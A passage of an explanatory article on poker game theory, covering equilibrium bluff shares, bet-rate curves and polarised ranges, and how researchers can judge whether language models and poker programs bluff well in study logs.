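| The pot | Worst 11% | Best 22% | Best 44% |
| Twice the pot | Worst 10% | Best 15% | Best 30% |

The bluff shares are still 25%, 33% and 40%, but the opponent folds a little more often than in the simpler game. Against a pot-sized bet, for example, the opponent folds 56% of the time instead of 50%. Most bluffing hands now win an occasional showdown, so a bluff has to earn more to beat checking. The folding formula is exact only when the bluffer's hand can never win a showdown.

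If the bet size is fixed, the first player does best when it equals the pot. *Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026) describes an equilibrium for the game in which players may choose any size. The strongest hands make the largest value bets, and the weakest hands make the largest bluffs. Each size comes from exactly two hands, one strong and one weak, in proportions that leave the opponent unsure whether to call. Being able to choose the size raises the first player's advantage from 1/18 to 1/14 of the pot.

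### Why equilibrium bluffs need no psychology

These calculations don't depend on what a player thinks, feels or wants the opponent to believe. Even if the bettor announced the strategy in advance and the opponent believed it, the opponent would do no better than break even by calling with a middling hand, because they couldn't see the bettor's cards.

According to van Honk, Will and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Testosterone Administration on Strategic Gambling in Poker Play*, von Neumann and Morgenstern saw giving a false impression of strength as a key reason for bluffing. But a program could follow the equilibrium strategy from a table of probabilities without any such aim. A language model whose bluff share is close to equilibrium may be playing well, but the match is no evidence that it means to mislead anyone.

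In equilibrium, players often bluff at random because no fixed choice is stable. In Kuhn poker, if the second player bet every jack after a check, the first player would call with every queen, and bluffing would lose money. If the second player never bet a jack, the first player would fold every queen, and bluffing would become profitable. Betting a third of the jacks removes the incentive to change in either direction.

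With more possible hands, a player may not need to randomise. For a pot-sized bet and a deck numbered 1 to 9, Krityakierne and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the first player always bets with 1, 8 and 9 and the second player always calls with 6 or higher. The first player bluffs only when dealt the 1, and the opponent, who can't see the card, is just as uncertain as if the player had tossed a coin. A model that always plays a particular weak hand the same way may therefore still have a good strategy. A researcher has to look at many different hands in the same betting situation to find out.

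Von Neumann's game has a non-random solution, but Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that this solution disappears when the first player can choose among many bet sizes. In Norman's solution for that case, a player with a low hand bluffs at random.

People can bluff at the right rate but with the wrong hands. Van Honk and colleagues had 20 women play a version of the 1944 game in which both players bid at the same time. At equilibrium, players bid high with every hand above 2/3 and with a quarter of the hands below it, chosen without regard to strength. After taking a placebo, the women bid high with 25.9% of the weaker hands, almost exactly the equilibrium rate. But they bid high more often with the better of those hands, a pattern that an observant opponent could have exploited and that a count of bluffs alone would not reveal.

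### When a good player should depart from equilibrium

Equilibrium is the right benchmark for a player who knows nothing about the opponent or who faces a very good one. Against an opponent with a known weakness, other strategies earn more.

Suppose the pot is $100, the bet is $100 and the opponent folds 60% of the time. Each bluff with a worthless hand then earns $20 on average, so the player should bluff with every worthless hand. If the opponent folds only 40% of the time, each bluff loses $20 on average and the player should never bluff. When the opponent folds about 50% of the time, a small change in that rate can shift the best bluffing frequency from 100% of worthless hands to 0%.

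In von Neumann's game, the best response to an opponent who calls every bet is to bet every hand above 0.5 and check the rest. A player who does this never bluffs and doesn't have a polarised range, so they fail both equilibrium tests while making the most money possible. A researcher judging a model's bluffing therefore needs to know how often its opponents fold and whether the model could have learned this. Grok's note that cautious players fold to repeated aggression is an argument for exploiting an opponent. If no more betting could have followed, Grok's $105 bet would have made money with a worthless hand as long as DeepSeek folded more than about 40% of the time.

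Exploiting an opponent is risky because it makes the player exploitable too. Suppose a player has a hand that is sure to win a quarter of the time and starts to bet every hand, so that three-quarters of the bets are bluffs. If each bet is $100 into a $100 pot, an opponent who notices can call every bet and earn an average of $125 per call.

Equilibrium play gives up some profit in exchange for safety. In von Neumann's game, an opponent who calls with every middling hand, or folds them all, loses nothing against an equilibrium bettor. Spears explains that these hands beat all the bluffs and none of the value bets, so it doesn't matter which of them the opponent calls with. To profit from such an opponent, the bettor has to leave equilibrium too, for example by value betting more hands against one who calls too much or bluffing more against one who folds too much. Some other errors lose money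 even against an equilibrium bettor, such as calling with a hand too weak to beat most bluffs or folding one of the very best hands.

Equilibrium strategies also exist for much larger games. In 2015, researchers essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, in which all bets have fixed sizes. *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (Newall, 2018) reports that their program, Cepheus, is so close to equilibrium that no one could beat it in a lifetime of play. Newall compared its first decision with the play of the professional Matt Hawrilenko in a 2008 match. Hawrilenko raised 86.8% of hands and Cepheus raises 82.5%, and both almost never just call. But Newall notes that an expert can also adjust to exploit an opponent's mistakes more.

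### Earlier rounds and hands that can improve

The formula for the bluff share applies to the last bet of a hand, and a player should bluff much more on earlier rounds. Ferguson and Ferguson give an example in which the pot is $20, the shorter stack is $260 and there are three rounds of pot-sized bets. The bettor holds a hand that is certain to win a quarter of the time, and no later card can change the result. The table shows what the bettor does in 96 such hands if the opponent never folds.

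| Round | Bet | Winning hands bet | Losing hands bet | Bluff share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 | 24 | 57 | 70% |
| Second | $60 | 24 | 30 | 56% |
| Third | $180 | 24 | 12 | 33% |

A player who calls the first bet may still face two larger bets before the showdown. This makes calling less attractive, so the bettor can include more bluffs in the first round and give up many of them later. If a researcher applied the last round's 33% bluff share to the first round, the bettor would seem to bluff more than twice as often as they should. The opponent's folding frequency, however, is 50% on every round.

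Both numbers change when weak hands can improve. Suppose the bettor's weak hands still win a fifth of the time, like the 8♦7♦ in the earlier semi-bluff example, and the strong hands always win. With a pot-sized bet and no further betting, Ferguson and Ferguson's model gives a share of weak hands of about 42% instead of 33%. A caller beats these hands only four times in five, so there must be more of them to make a call worthwhile. The bettor also needs the opponent to fold only about 43% of the time, because the bettor can still win after a call.

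On the flop and turn in real hold'em, both complications occur together, and each player's range depends on everything that happened before. Ferguson and Ferguson remark that it would be "truly remarkable" if two players agreed on the chance that one of them had a winning hand, yet their simplest model assumes that they do. For these spots, researchers need a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies, and they have to specify which hands each player could hold and which bet sizes to consider.

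### Three or more players

In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy earns on average at least what the game is worth to them at equilibrium, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee no longer holds with three or more players, because equilibrium means only that no single player can gain by changing strategy while everyone else keeps theirs.

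In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game* (1950), Nash and Shapley showed that a player can sometimes shift money from one opponent to the other without changing their own expected result, even while playing an equilibrium strategy. Their game has only high and low cards and one size of bet. When the ante, the chips each player puts in before the deal, is about 1.04 times the bet, the second player has many equilibrium strategies to choose from. The second player loses 4.75% of an ante per hand with any of them, but the choice can raise the first player's loss from 7.55% to 8.26% and the third player's gain from 12.30% to 13.01%.

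At slightly higher antes, three players can each choose a strategy that belongs to some equilibrium and still not be in equilibrium together. When the ante equals the bet, the third player wins about 12% of an ante per hand at equilibrium, but is guaranteed less than 2% if the other two work together.

This matters for language models because many of their games have more than two players, including the seven-player game where Grok bet its A♥8♣. Only Grok and DeepSeek were left in that hand from the flop onwards, but a two-player equilibrium can't determine the ranges they started the flop with, because those depended on how all seven models played before it.

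## Does the model's betting follow the true strength of its hand?

To find out, a researcher needs a record of every decision the model made in a given spot, including checks, and the cards it held each time. A bet-rate curve then shows how often the model bet at each level of hand strength. If the curve is flat, hand strength didn't affect how often the model bet. If it is near zero for every weak hand, the model didn't bluff. The researcher has to compare any other curve with chance and with good play in the same game.

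### Drawing the curve

The researcher first collects decisions from one spot in which the model could either check or bet. Decisions about calling or raising an opponent's bet belong in separate groups, because the model then has different options and faces a stronger range. The researcher then computes the strength of each hand, sorts the hands into classes, and calculates the share of decisions in each class that were bets. Here is an invented example with 30 decisions on the river.

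| Hand strength | Decisions | Bets | Bet rate | Bets expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| Middle third | 10 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| Strongest third | 10 | 10 | 100% | 5 |

With ten decisions in a class, an observed bet rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 80%. With a hundred decisions, the range shrinks to about 40% to 60%.

Whether a player bluffs too often depends partly on how often they bet strong hands. In *To Bluff like a Man or Fold like a Girl?*, Palomäki, Yan and colleagues (2016) recruited 502 people through online poker forums and gave them four simulated river decisions, always with a weak hand. The participants bluffed 45% of the time, betting an average of about $211 into a pot of about $302. For a bet of that size, the formula for the last bet allows 29% of bets to be bluffs. But the experiment included no strong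 hands, so Palomäki and colleagues had to assume, on the advice of two professionals, that a player in this situation has a winning hand half the time and always bets it. Under that assumption, 31% of bets are bluffs, which is close to ideal. If players had a winning hand only a third of the time, the share would be 47%, which is far too high.

In hold'em, exact situations rarely recur because there are about 2.6 million possible sets of five community cards. A researcher can instead group similar situations, for example by round, position, earlier betting and pot size. If the groups are too broad, the curve mixes situations in which a player should play the same cards differently.

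### Which measure of strength?

The simplest measure of hand strength is the hand's rank, such as high card, one pair or two pair, but rank doesn't show how the hand compares with what others could hold. Equity against random cards measures this by counting how many of the opponent's possible hands the player would beat. Equity against the opponent's likely range also accounts for the betting so far.

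Suppose a player holds K♥7♥ on the river and the board is K♠9♦6♣4♥2♠. The opponent reraised before the flop, and we assume they would do that only with two aces, two kings, two queens, two jacks, or an ace and a king.

| Measure | Result for K♥7♥ |
|---|---|
| Hand rank | One pair |
| Equity against random cards | 84% |
| Equity against the assumed range | 44% |
| Equity when called, if queens and jacks fold | 0% |

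K♥7♥ is a strong hand against random cards, because it beats 831 of the 990 hands an opponent could hold. It is middling against the assumed range, because it beats only the queens and jacks. If the opponent would fold those, a bet with K♥7♥ could never win a showdown. The same bet would look like a value bet if judged by the second row of the table and a bluff if judged by the last.

*PokerSkill* includes a similar correction in its instructions to language models. After a reraise before the flop, a pair of the highest card on the table with a weak side card counts only as much as a second-highest pair would in an ordinary raised pot. Its program also grades the hand for the model. In one example, the prompt labels the hand "trash" and lists a bluff, a small bet and a check as the reasonable options. A bet-rate curve from such games would partly measure the program's judgement of the cards.

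Anyone can reproduce equity against random cards. Equity against a range is closer to what a good player considers, but it depends on the researcher's estimate of that range. In games between language models, the researcher can estimate the range from the log, which contains the hands the opponent held whenever the betting went the same way. A researcher should draw the curve with both measures and distrust any conclusion that holds with only one.

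The opponent's actual cards in a single hand are a poor basis for the curve, because the model couldn't see them.

### What chance alone would produce

A player who bets at random has a flat bet-rate curve, and the share of their bets that count as bluffs equals the share of weak hands among their decisions. In the invented example, a third of the hands are weak, so a random bettor's bluff share would average 33%, which is also the equilibrium share for a pot-sized bet.

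Singla and colleagues count a bet or raise after the flop as a bluff if the model's equity is below 35%, and divide the number of bluffs by all its bets and raises after the flop. To interpret this score, readers would need to know how often the model had less than 35% equity when it could bet. If that was 40% of the time, a model that bet at random would score 40%, and a lower score might mean only that the model preferred to bet good hands. The same paper presents Grok's turn bet with A♥8♣ as a bluff, but the cut-off would exclude it because the hand was ahead of 57% of all possible hands.

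The deal is never perfectly even, so a random bettor's results will vary around the baseline. To measure how much, a researcher can keep the model's sequence of bets and checks in a spot and randomly reassign the hole cards among those decisions. This breaks any link between cards and bets while preserving the number of bets and the mix of hands. Repeating the shuffle several thousand times produces a distribution of results that chance could produce, and the researcher can see where the real result falls in it.

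Suppose a model faces 20 decisions, eight of them with weak hands, and bets ten times, only once with a weak hand. Randomly shuffling the hands among the decisions would put four weak hands among the ten bets on average, and one or none only about 1% of the time. The model was therefore very probably avoiding bets with weak hands.

In the table of 30 decisions, the model bet every strong hand, no middling hands and five weak ones. Shuffling would leave the middle third without a bet only about once in 10,000 attempts. A researcher who counted only weak bets would miss this pattern and conclude that the cards made no difference, because five is exactly the number that chance predicts. A better test measures how far the bet rates in all the classes differ from the overall rate. The researcher should choose the measure before looking at the results, because with enough measures to choose from,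 one will look unusual by luck.

If a researcher has grouped similar spots, the community cards will differ from spot to spot, and a shuffled hand could contain a card that is already on the table. It is safer to shuffle the strength scores instead of the hands. If the model changes its style during a long match, the researcher should also shuffle only within short stretches of play.

Beating the shuffled results shows only that the model's bets depend on its cards. A player who bets strong hands and never bluffs would pass this test easily. A large sample can also make a tiny dependence detectable, so the size of the differences between bet rates matters as much as the test.

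### Two programs that bluff in Leduc hold'em

The study by Začiragić and colleagues is one of the few to break bluffs down by card. Using their 52-card deck, they trained DQN, which learns by trial and error, and CFR, which seeks an equilibrium strategy, against each other for 100,000 games, then evaluated them over another 100,000. They counted bluffs both with their fixed cut-off, an unpaired nine or lower, and with their statistical detector, which compares a hand with others that led to the same raise. They counted a bluff as successful if the opponent folded immediately.

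| Program | Success rate, fixed cut-off | Success rate, statistical detector | Cards it bluffed with most, fixed cut-off | Cards it bluffed with most, statistical detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 36% | 37% | Sevens to nines | Fives to sevens |
| DQN | 34% | 39% | Fours and fives | Fives and sixes |

CFR attempted more bluffs than DQN by both measures. The researchers suggest that CFR has to bluff to remain unpredictable, whereas DQN bluffs only when it estimates that a bluff will be profitable.

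These results are hard to interpret without a baseline. Under the fixed cut-off, 62% of hands in this game count as weak before the shared card appears, and 58% do afterwards. If every hand reached the second round, about 60% of the raises made by a program that raised at random would look like bluffs. Začiragić and colleagues report the number of bluffs without comparing it to a baseline of this kind.

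The fixed cut-off also excludes raises with a ten or better from the count of bluffs. CFR's count rises with the rank of the card from two to nine, but if CFR raised even more often with tens, jacks and queens, that rise would just reflect an ordinary preference for better cards. The researchers describe CFR as bluffing the way people do, with hands that will probably lose but still have some chance. The bet rates for all thirteen ranks would show whether that is right.

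The statistical detector has a different weakness. It uses the games' payoffs instead of average earnings, and the payoff of a single hand depends heavily on whether the opponent happened to fold. If the detector was more likely to select raises that had succeeded, it would overstate the success rate. The two detectors give fairly similar rates, so any such bias was probably modest.

The success rates measure the opponent's play more than the bluffer's. DQN folded to 36% of CFR's weak raises, but against a player who never folds, the same bluffs would never have succeeded. An opponent also can't see the cards, so it should fold to strong raises about as often as to weak ones in the same situation. Začiragić and colleagues acknowledge that success depends on the opponent's willingness to fold, but they also take the similar rates as a sign that the two programs were about equally competent.

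It is also unclear whether a 36% success rate is good, because the rate a bluff needs depends on the size of the pot. A raise in the second round costs four chips. If neither player raised in the first round, the pot holds four chips, and a bluff with a hopeless hand must succeed half the time to break even, so a 36% rate loses chips. If there was one raise and a call in the first round, the pot holds eight chips, and the bluff needs to succeed only a third of the time, so the same rate makes a profit.

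*Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold'em* (Začiragić, 2025), an earlier version of the experiment, used the standard six-card deck, trained the programs against each other for 10,000 games and counted any raise with an unpaired jack or queen as a bluff. In this version, DQN bluffed much more than CFR. Začiragić's explanation was that DQN pursues reward aggressively while CFR plays cautiously, roughly the opposite of the explanation for the later result. The deck, the cut-off for a bluff and the amount of training all differed, so the two findings could both be correct for their own games, but neither supports a general claim about which kind of program bluffs more.

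In the six-card games, DQN made more than 13,000 weak raises with each of the two queens and nearly 9,000 with each of the two jacks. It would have received each card about 16,700 times in 100,000 games, so it made roughly 0.8 weak raises per game when it held a queen and 0.5 when it held a jack. These are averages rather than probabilities, because a player can raise more than once in a game. Without the figures for kings, we can't tell whether DQN was bluffing or raising more often as its cards got better.

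Začiragić also counted how often each program folded to bluffs made with each card. DQN folded mostly to queens. Začiragić suggests that DQN found these bluffs more credible, but DQN couldn't see CFR's card. CFR made most of its weak raises with queens, which is enough to explain the pattern.

CFR folded almost only when DQN held a jack, even though DQN bluffed more with queens. The timing of DQN's raises probably explains this. Neither program folded to any of these raises before the shared card appeared, but folding was the most common response afterwards. If DQN raised its queens mainly in the first round and its jacks mainly in the second, CFR would fold mostly to jacks even with no information about DQN's hand. Separate curves for each round would show whether this happened, which is why the first step is to group decisions by spot.

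### The right average with the wrong hands

In the game that van Honk and colleagues used, each player held a hand numbered from 0 to 1, and both bid either 10 or 30 points at the same time. If the bids matched, the higher hand won. Otherwise the low bidder could fold and lose 10 points, or call and play for 30. At equilibrium, players never call, and they bluff with 25% of their hands below 2/3.

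The 25% applies equally to the worst hand and to one just below 2/3. To see why, suppose the opponent bids high with a fraction q of their weak hands, spread evenly. A player whose own weak hand gets slightly better will win a few more showdowns. If the player has bid high, the extra wins come against the opponent's bluffs, which are a fraction q of weak hands, and each showdown is for 30 points. If the player has bid low, the extra wins come against the opponent's low bids, which are a fraction 1 − q, and each is for 10 points. The improvement is worth the same either way when

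**30q = 10(1 − q),**

which gives q = 25%. A better weak hand is then no more and no less suitable for bluffing than a worse one.

After a placebo, the women in the experiment bluffed at almost exactly this rate, but more often with the better of their weak hands. To measure how strongly their bluffing depended on the hand, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability p of a high bid changes with the value h of the hand:

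**log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bh.**

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of bluffing. Each participant has her own starting level a, so that differences between bold and cautious players don't distort the slope b. At equilibrium, b is zero for the weak hands. The estimate of b was 7.69 with a standard error of 0.42, about 18 standard errors from zero.

A slope of 7.69 means the odds of bluffing roughly double each time the hand's strength rises by 0.1. A curve with this slope and the women's average bluffing rate of 25.9% would give a rate of about 2% with the worst possible hand, 18% at a strength of 0.33, 44% at 0.5 and 74% just below 2/3.

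In an extreme version of this pattern, a player bids high with every hand above 0.5 and low with every hand below it. This player also bluffs with exactly 25% of weak hands, but an opponent can tell from each bid whether the hand is above or below 0.5. An opponent who never bluffs, bidding high only with hands above 2/3 and folding to high bids with the rest, will win about 0.8 points a round on average, whereas no opponent can come out ahead on average against an equilibrium player.

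The experiment was designed to study testosterone. After a dose of the hormone, the same women bluffed with 25.3% of their weak hands, almost the same share as before. But the slope rose to 9.50, and they bluffed less with the worst third of hands.

A flat line is the right comparison for this game but not for most others. In the version of von Neumann's game where only one player can bet, a called bluff always loses, so that player bluffs only with the worst hands. In the simultaneous game, both players may be bluffing, and a better hand then helps.

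The pattern changes again with three players. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) considers three-player Kuhn poker with a fourth card, an ace. At equilibrium, players sometimes bluff with a jack or queen, and sometimes check a king or ace to tempt another player to bet. In hold'em, according to *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026), a player may check a stronger hand because it does well at showdown, and bet a weaker one because the betting range needs bluffs. So the expected curve for hold'em may not rise steadily, and a researcher has to get it from a solver.

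A regression with a single slope also works less well in some games, because its curve can only rise or fall. If a player bets very weak and very strong hands but checks middling ones, the fitted curve will miss the dip. Calculating separate bet rates for each class of hand avoids this problem. Van Honk and colleagues also divided the weak hands into three equal ranges, which let them locate the effect of testosterone among the worst hands.

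### Hands that never reach a showdown

Public records of poker usually omit the hands of successful bluffers, because players who win when everyone else folds can keep their cards hidden. This distorts the bet-rate curve, sometimes in unexpected ways.

In Friedman's example of a pot-sized bet, the player has the winning hand a quarter of the time. In 48 hands, the player bets all 12 winners and 6 of the 36 losers, and checks the other 30. The opponent calls half of the bets. If the players show their cards only at showdown, the record will contain 6 of the winning bets, 3 of the bluffs and all 30 checks. The player will seem to have bluffed with 3 of 33 losing hands, or 9%, when the true rate is 6 of 36, or 17%.

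The record does, however, give the correct bluff share. Three of its nine bets are bluffs, the same third as in the full set of bets, because the opponent couldn't tell which bets to call. The match is only approximate when the opponent's own cards make some of the bettor's hands less likely. A researcher with incomplete records can therefore learn something about the bluff share on the river but will underestimate how often a player bluffs with weak hands.

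On earlier rounds, even the bluff share is unreliable. A player who bluffs on the flop, gets called and then folds to a bet on the turn never shows the hand. Strong hands are more likely to reach showdown, so judging flop bets by the hands shown there will make them look stronger than they were overall.

Games between language models avoid the problem if the software logs every card. For *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em between ten models on Kaggle, a platform for AI competitions. The two models in a match played each sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Both therefore got the same deals, so any difference between their bet-rate curves is less likely to come from one receiving better cards.

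Their software also reveals both players' cards to the models after every hand, including hands that end with a fold, and each model sees the history of the current 100 hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did this to help the models learn about their opponents faster. But an opponent who sees every successful bluff will discover much sooner that a player bluffs too often, so the same models may bluff at different rates when folded cards stay hidden.

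### What language models do with weak, middling and strong cards

Studies of language models often report averages over all hands, which don't show whether a model raises more often with stronger cards. Rong and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 raised before the flop about 21% of the time at a table of its own copies, compared with 6% to 15% for the three most cautious models. A model could reach 21% by raising its best fifth of hands or by raising at random. A high win rate isn't a reliable sign of strong cards either, because a cautious player at a table of cautious players often wins when everyone else folds. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 81% of the hands it entered against copies of itself, but 52% when the models played each other. GPT-5.4 won 40% against its own copies and 58% against the other models.

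Zhuang and colleagues found that GPT-4 reraised before the flop only with two aces, two kings, or an ace and king of the same suit, which together make up 16 of the 1,326 possible starting hands. A Llama model also reraised with some weaker hands, such as a king and ten of different suits. But in the 80 hands for which they give figures, GPT-4 bet or raised more than three times as often per round as Llama, so an overall measure of aggression would not have revealed its lack of bluffs.

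*Skill Issue* comes closest to a full bet-rate curve for language models. It reports how often three small models (about three to four billion parameters each) bet with each card in Kuhn poker when they could either check or bet. Each model played 28,800 games against a copy of itself, with the instructions in eight languages. The table below shows the averages across languages. Its last row gives the version of the equilibrium that *AlphaExploitem* (2026) used as a test opponent for a poker program. In that version, both players bet at the same rates when nobody has bet yet.

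| Player | Bets with a jack | Bets with a queen | Bets with a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 1.7% | 55.1% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 34.5% | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| Ministral 3 (Mistral) | 44.4% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Equilibrium | 33.3% | 0% | 100% |

Gemma almost never bluffed, so its opponent could be nearly certain that a bet meant a queen or a king. Qwen bet its jacks at almost exactly the equilibrium rate, but it also bet 72% of its queens. Equilibrium players always check queens, because a good opponent would call only with a king. A study that reported only the jack rate might have missed this and concluded that Qwen had learned to bluff correctly.

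Ministral's curve is the closest to random. If the three cards came up equally often at these decisions, jacks would account for about 26% of its bets, very near the equilibrium share of 25%. But Ministral also folded a king to a bet 16% of the time, and a king can't lose. With the instructions in Hebrew, it bet 41% of jacks, 46% of queens and 55% of kings, and 21% of its actions were invalid. Its many bets with jacks look more like poor control over its play than a bluffing strategy.

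Qwen's betting also depended heavily on the language of the instructions. It bet with a jack 22.5% of the time in Spanish and 47.4% of the time in Arabic, with the same cards and rules. Gemma's rate stayed between 0.8% and 2.4% in every language.

The equilibrium is only a rough guide, because each game lasted three rounds and the player with more chips at the end won. A model that is ahead before the last round has a reason to avoid risk, and one that is behind has a reason to take it. Betting a queen could also make sense against an opponent who calls with jacks, and *Skill Issue* doesn't report how often opponents did that. The three models are also far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, which may play differently.

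In all 24 combinations of model and language, the model bet queens more often than jacks, and kings more often than queens. The equilibrium betting rate instead drops to zero for queens.

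## Does the model bet its strongest and weakest hands and check the middle?

A model with a polarised range bets its strongest and weakest hands and checks the ones in between. In Kuhn poker, this means it bets less often with the queen, the only middle card, than with the jack or king. Hold'em has no single middle hand, so a researcher has to look for a dip in the bet rate across hand strengths and then check whether the bets contain bluffs and strong hands in the right proportion.

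### Looking for the dip

Suppose a model makes 200 river decisions in which it can check or bet, always with $100 in the pot. The researcher ranks its hands by equity against the opponent's likely range and divides them into five equal classes.

| Hand strength | Decisions | Half-pot bets | Pot-sized bets | Bet rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 40 | 15 | 3 | 45% |
| Second fifth | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
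| Middle fifth | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fourth fifth | 40 | 6 | 0 | 15% |
| Strongest fifth | 40 | 9 | 27 | 90% |

The model bet 45% of its weakest hands, 90% of its strongest and only 5% of the 120 hands in between. The researcher should compare the weakest and strongest hands with the middle separately, because a player who never bluffs but always bets the strongest fifth would also have a high average betting rate across the two groups combined.

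The researcher can test whether chance could explain the bets at the weak end by setting aside the strongest fifth of hands and shuffling the decisions among the other 160. On average, six of the 24 bets would fall in the weakest fifth. Eighteen or more would fall there in fewer than one in a million shuffles.

In von Neumann's game, a player making pot-sized bets bluffs with the worst 11% of hands, which is only a little over half of the weakest fifth. A betting rate of 45% at the weak end therefore doesn't mean that the model is timid.

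A correlation coefficient would miss the dip, because it measures how closely the data follow a straight line. If we number the classes from 1 to 5, the correlation between strength and betting in this example is 0.32. A second player who bets 4, 7, 12, 17 and 20 hands from the same five classes has the same correlation, even though this player's bet rate climbs steadily from 10% to 50%. If a player bet both ends equally often and never bet the middle, the correlation would be zero, and a researcher might conclude that the cards made no difference.

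A regression can detect the dip if it includes the square of hand strength:

**log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bh + ch².**

Here p is the probability of a bet and h is the strength of the hand. A positive c means that the curve bends upwards. The researcher also has to check that the curve's lowest point lies among the medium-strength hands, since a curve that only rises can bend upwards too.

### Counting the bluffs at each bet size

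The next step is to compute the bluff share for each bet size and compare it with the equilibrium share for the last bet of a hand. In the example, the bets from the weakest fifth are the bluffs.

| Size of bet | Bets | Bluffs | Bluff share | Equilibrium share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 30 | 15 | 50% | 25% |
| The pot | 30 | 3 | 10% | 33% |
| Both together | 60 | 18 | 30% | 25% to 33% |

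The overall share of bluffs looks right, but the model bluffs far too often with small bets and far too rarely with large ones. If its true shares matched the equilibrium shares, a gap this wide would appear at either size in only about 1 in 300 samples.

The model is easy to beat despite its polarised range, because an opponent who noticed its betting pattern could profit with any middling hand. Calling a $50 bet would win $150 half the time and lose $50 the other half, for an average gain of $50. Calling a $100 bet would lose $70 on average, so the opponent would fold, and the model's best hands would win nothing beyond the pot.

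### The chart of starting hands

Before the flop, players look for the same patterns in a chart. At this stage, suits matter only if the two hole cards share one, so the 1,326 possible hands reduce to 169 types. The chart arranges these in a 13-by-13 grid, with rows and columns running from ace down to two. The 13 pairs lie on the diagonal, with the 78 suited combinations of two different ranks above it and the 78 unsuited ones below. Provost and colleagues colour each cell red for a raise, green for a call or check, and blue for a fold.

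The cells are the same size but represent different numbers of card combinations. A player can receive a given pair in six ways, a given suited hand in four and a given unsuited hand in 12. A patch of red above the diagonal therefore represents a third as many raises as an equal patch below it.

The researchers charted the play of GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and their opponent, the near-equilibrium program GTO Wizard AI. When GPT-5.3 acted first, it raised and folded at the wrong frequencies. In the big blind, it reraised with only its very best hands and no weak ones. The models also mixed their play far less than the program did, meaning that they more often played a given hand the same way every time.

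If the charts come from the 5,000 hands that each model played, the pattern across a whole chart is more reliable than the colour of any one cell. A model would act first in about 2,500 hands and hold a particular suited combination in only seven or eight of them. A model that raised that combination 10% of the time would have a 45% chance of never raising it in so few hands.

Such a range makes both the model's calls and its reraises easy to read. Suppose a model reraises only with two aces, two kings, two queens, or an ace and a king, which make up 34 of the 1,326 starting hands. A call then rules out all 34, and the opponent can bet heavily later without fearing two aces, so Zhuang and colleagues advise players to sometimes hold back with aces. A large river bet from a player who never bluffs is just as easy to read, and the opponent can fold everything but the strongest hands.

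### Why reasoning about one hand at a time fails

Provost and colleagues saw the models reason hand by hand. For example, GPT-5.3 faced a raise while holding Q♦9♠, which it mistook for a suited hand. It wrote in its notes that the hand "can mix into some 3-bets" (reraises before the flop), but it called because calling was "the highest-EV baseline" (EV is expected value, the average amount an action wins).

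A model can't find the right betting frequencies by asking which action earns more. If an equilibrium player sometimes bets and sometimes checks the same hand, both actions must earn the same on average, as *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* explains. The right frequency leaves the caller indifferent between calling and folding, and it depends on every hand the bettor might hold.

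In the same paper, researchers asked language models in eight configurations to state a probability for each action instead of choosing one. The action the models rated most likely matched the solver's most frequent action 57% of the time. When the researchers added short rules derived from the solver, agreement rose to 76%, and the distance between the stated and correct probabilities roughly halved. The models therefore often misjudged how often to take each action, even when they only had to state the probabilities.

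### Money mistakes and frequency mistakes

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take and that loses money even against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is taking an action from the equilibrium strategy too often or too rarely.

Their example is rock-paper-scissors, in which equilibrium players choose each option a third of the time. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against such an opponent, because every option does. But an opponent who notices will play paper and win every round.

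In Kuhn poker, some mistakes lose chips immediately and others only after the opponent adjusts. Suppose the first player follows the equilibrium strategy of checking every card, and the second player can then check or bet. With a jack, the second player earns nothing on average from either action, so bluffing with every jack instead of a third of them loses nothing until the opponent adjusts. With a queen, checking earns one chip on average and betting earns half a chip, because jacks fold and kings call. In *Skill Issue*, Qwen bet with queens 72% of the time, and each of those bets would earn half a chip less on average than checking against this opponent.

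A match against a fixed equilibrium program can therefore detect only expected-value mistakes. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so a model loses nothing by never bluffing in a spot where bluffing and checking earn the same. Provost and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call the models "likely highly exploitable", but they inferred this from the charts and did not measure it.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) measured this in much smaller games. The researchers wrote a program that invents two-player betting games with new rules, and they computed the equilibrium for 27 of them. Five leading models broke even against equilibrium opponents, and GPT-6 Astra made 99% of its decisions without losing expected value. The researchers also calculated how much an ideal opponent could gain from the models' frequency mistakes alone, with all their other moves held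 at equilibrium. The gain was about 0.02 chips a deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 against the leading models on average and 0.13 against the weakest ones. For comparison, the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips a deal to the equilibrium players.

Frequency mistakes were common in these games but cost little. They may cost more in no-limit hold'em, where bets can be many times larger than the blinds and each hand has up to four rounds of betting.

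Tests with one correct answer per question can't detect frequency mistakes either. Zhuang and colleagues built their benchmark from hands where the solver chooses one action more than half the time, and they count only that action as correct. If the solver bets a hand 60% of the time and checks it 40%, a model that always bets gets full marks, while one that matches the solver's frequencies scores 60%. In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, Sattiraju ran seven newer models on the same 11,000 questions at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's replies. The best model chose the solver's main action 60% of the time, but that score doesn't measure whether it can mix actions.

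### Varied play is not the same as mixing

Singla and colleagues include a "strategic mixing" score in their profile of each model. They group the model's decisions by betting round and position at the table, and keep the groups with at least ten decisions. For each group they compute

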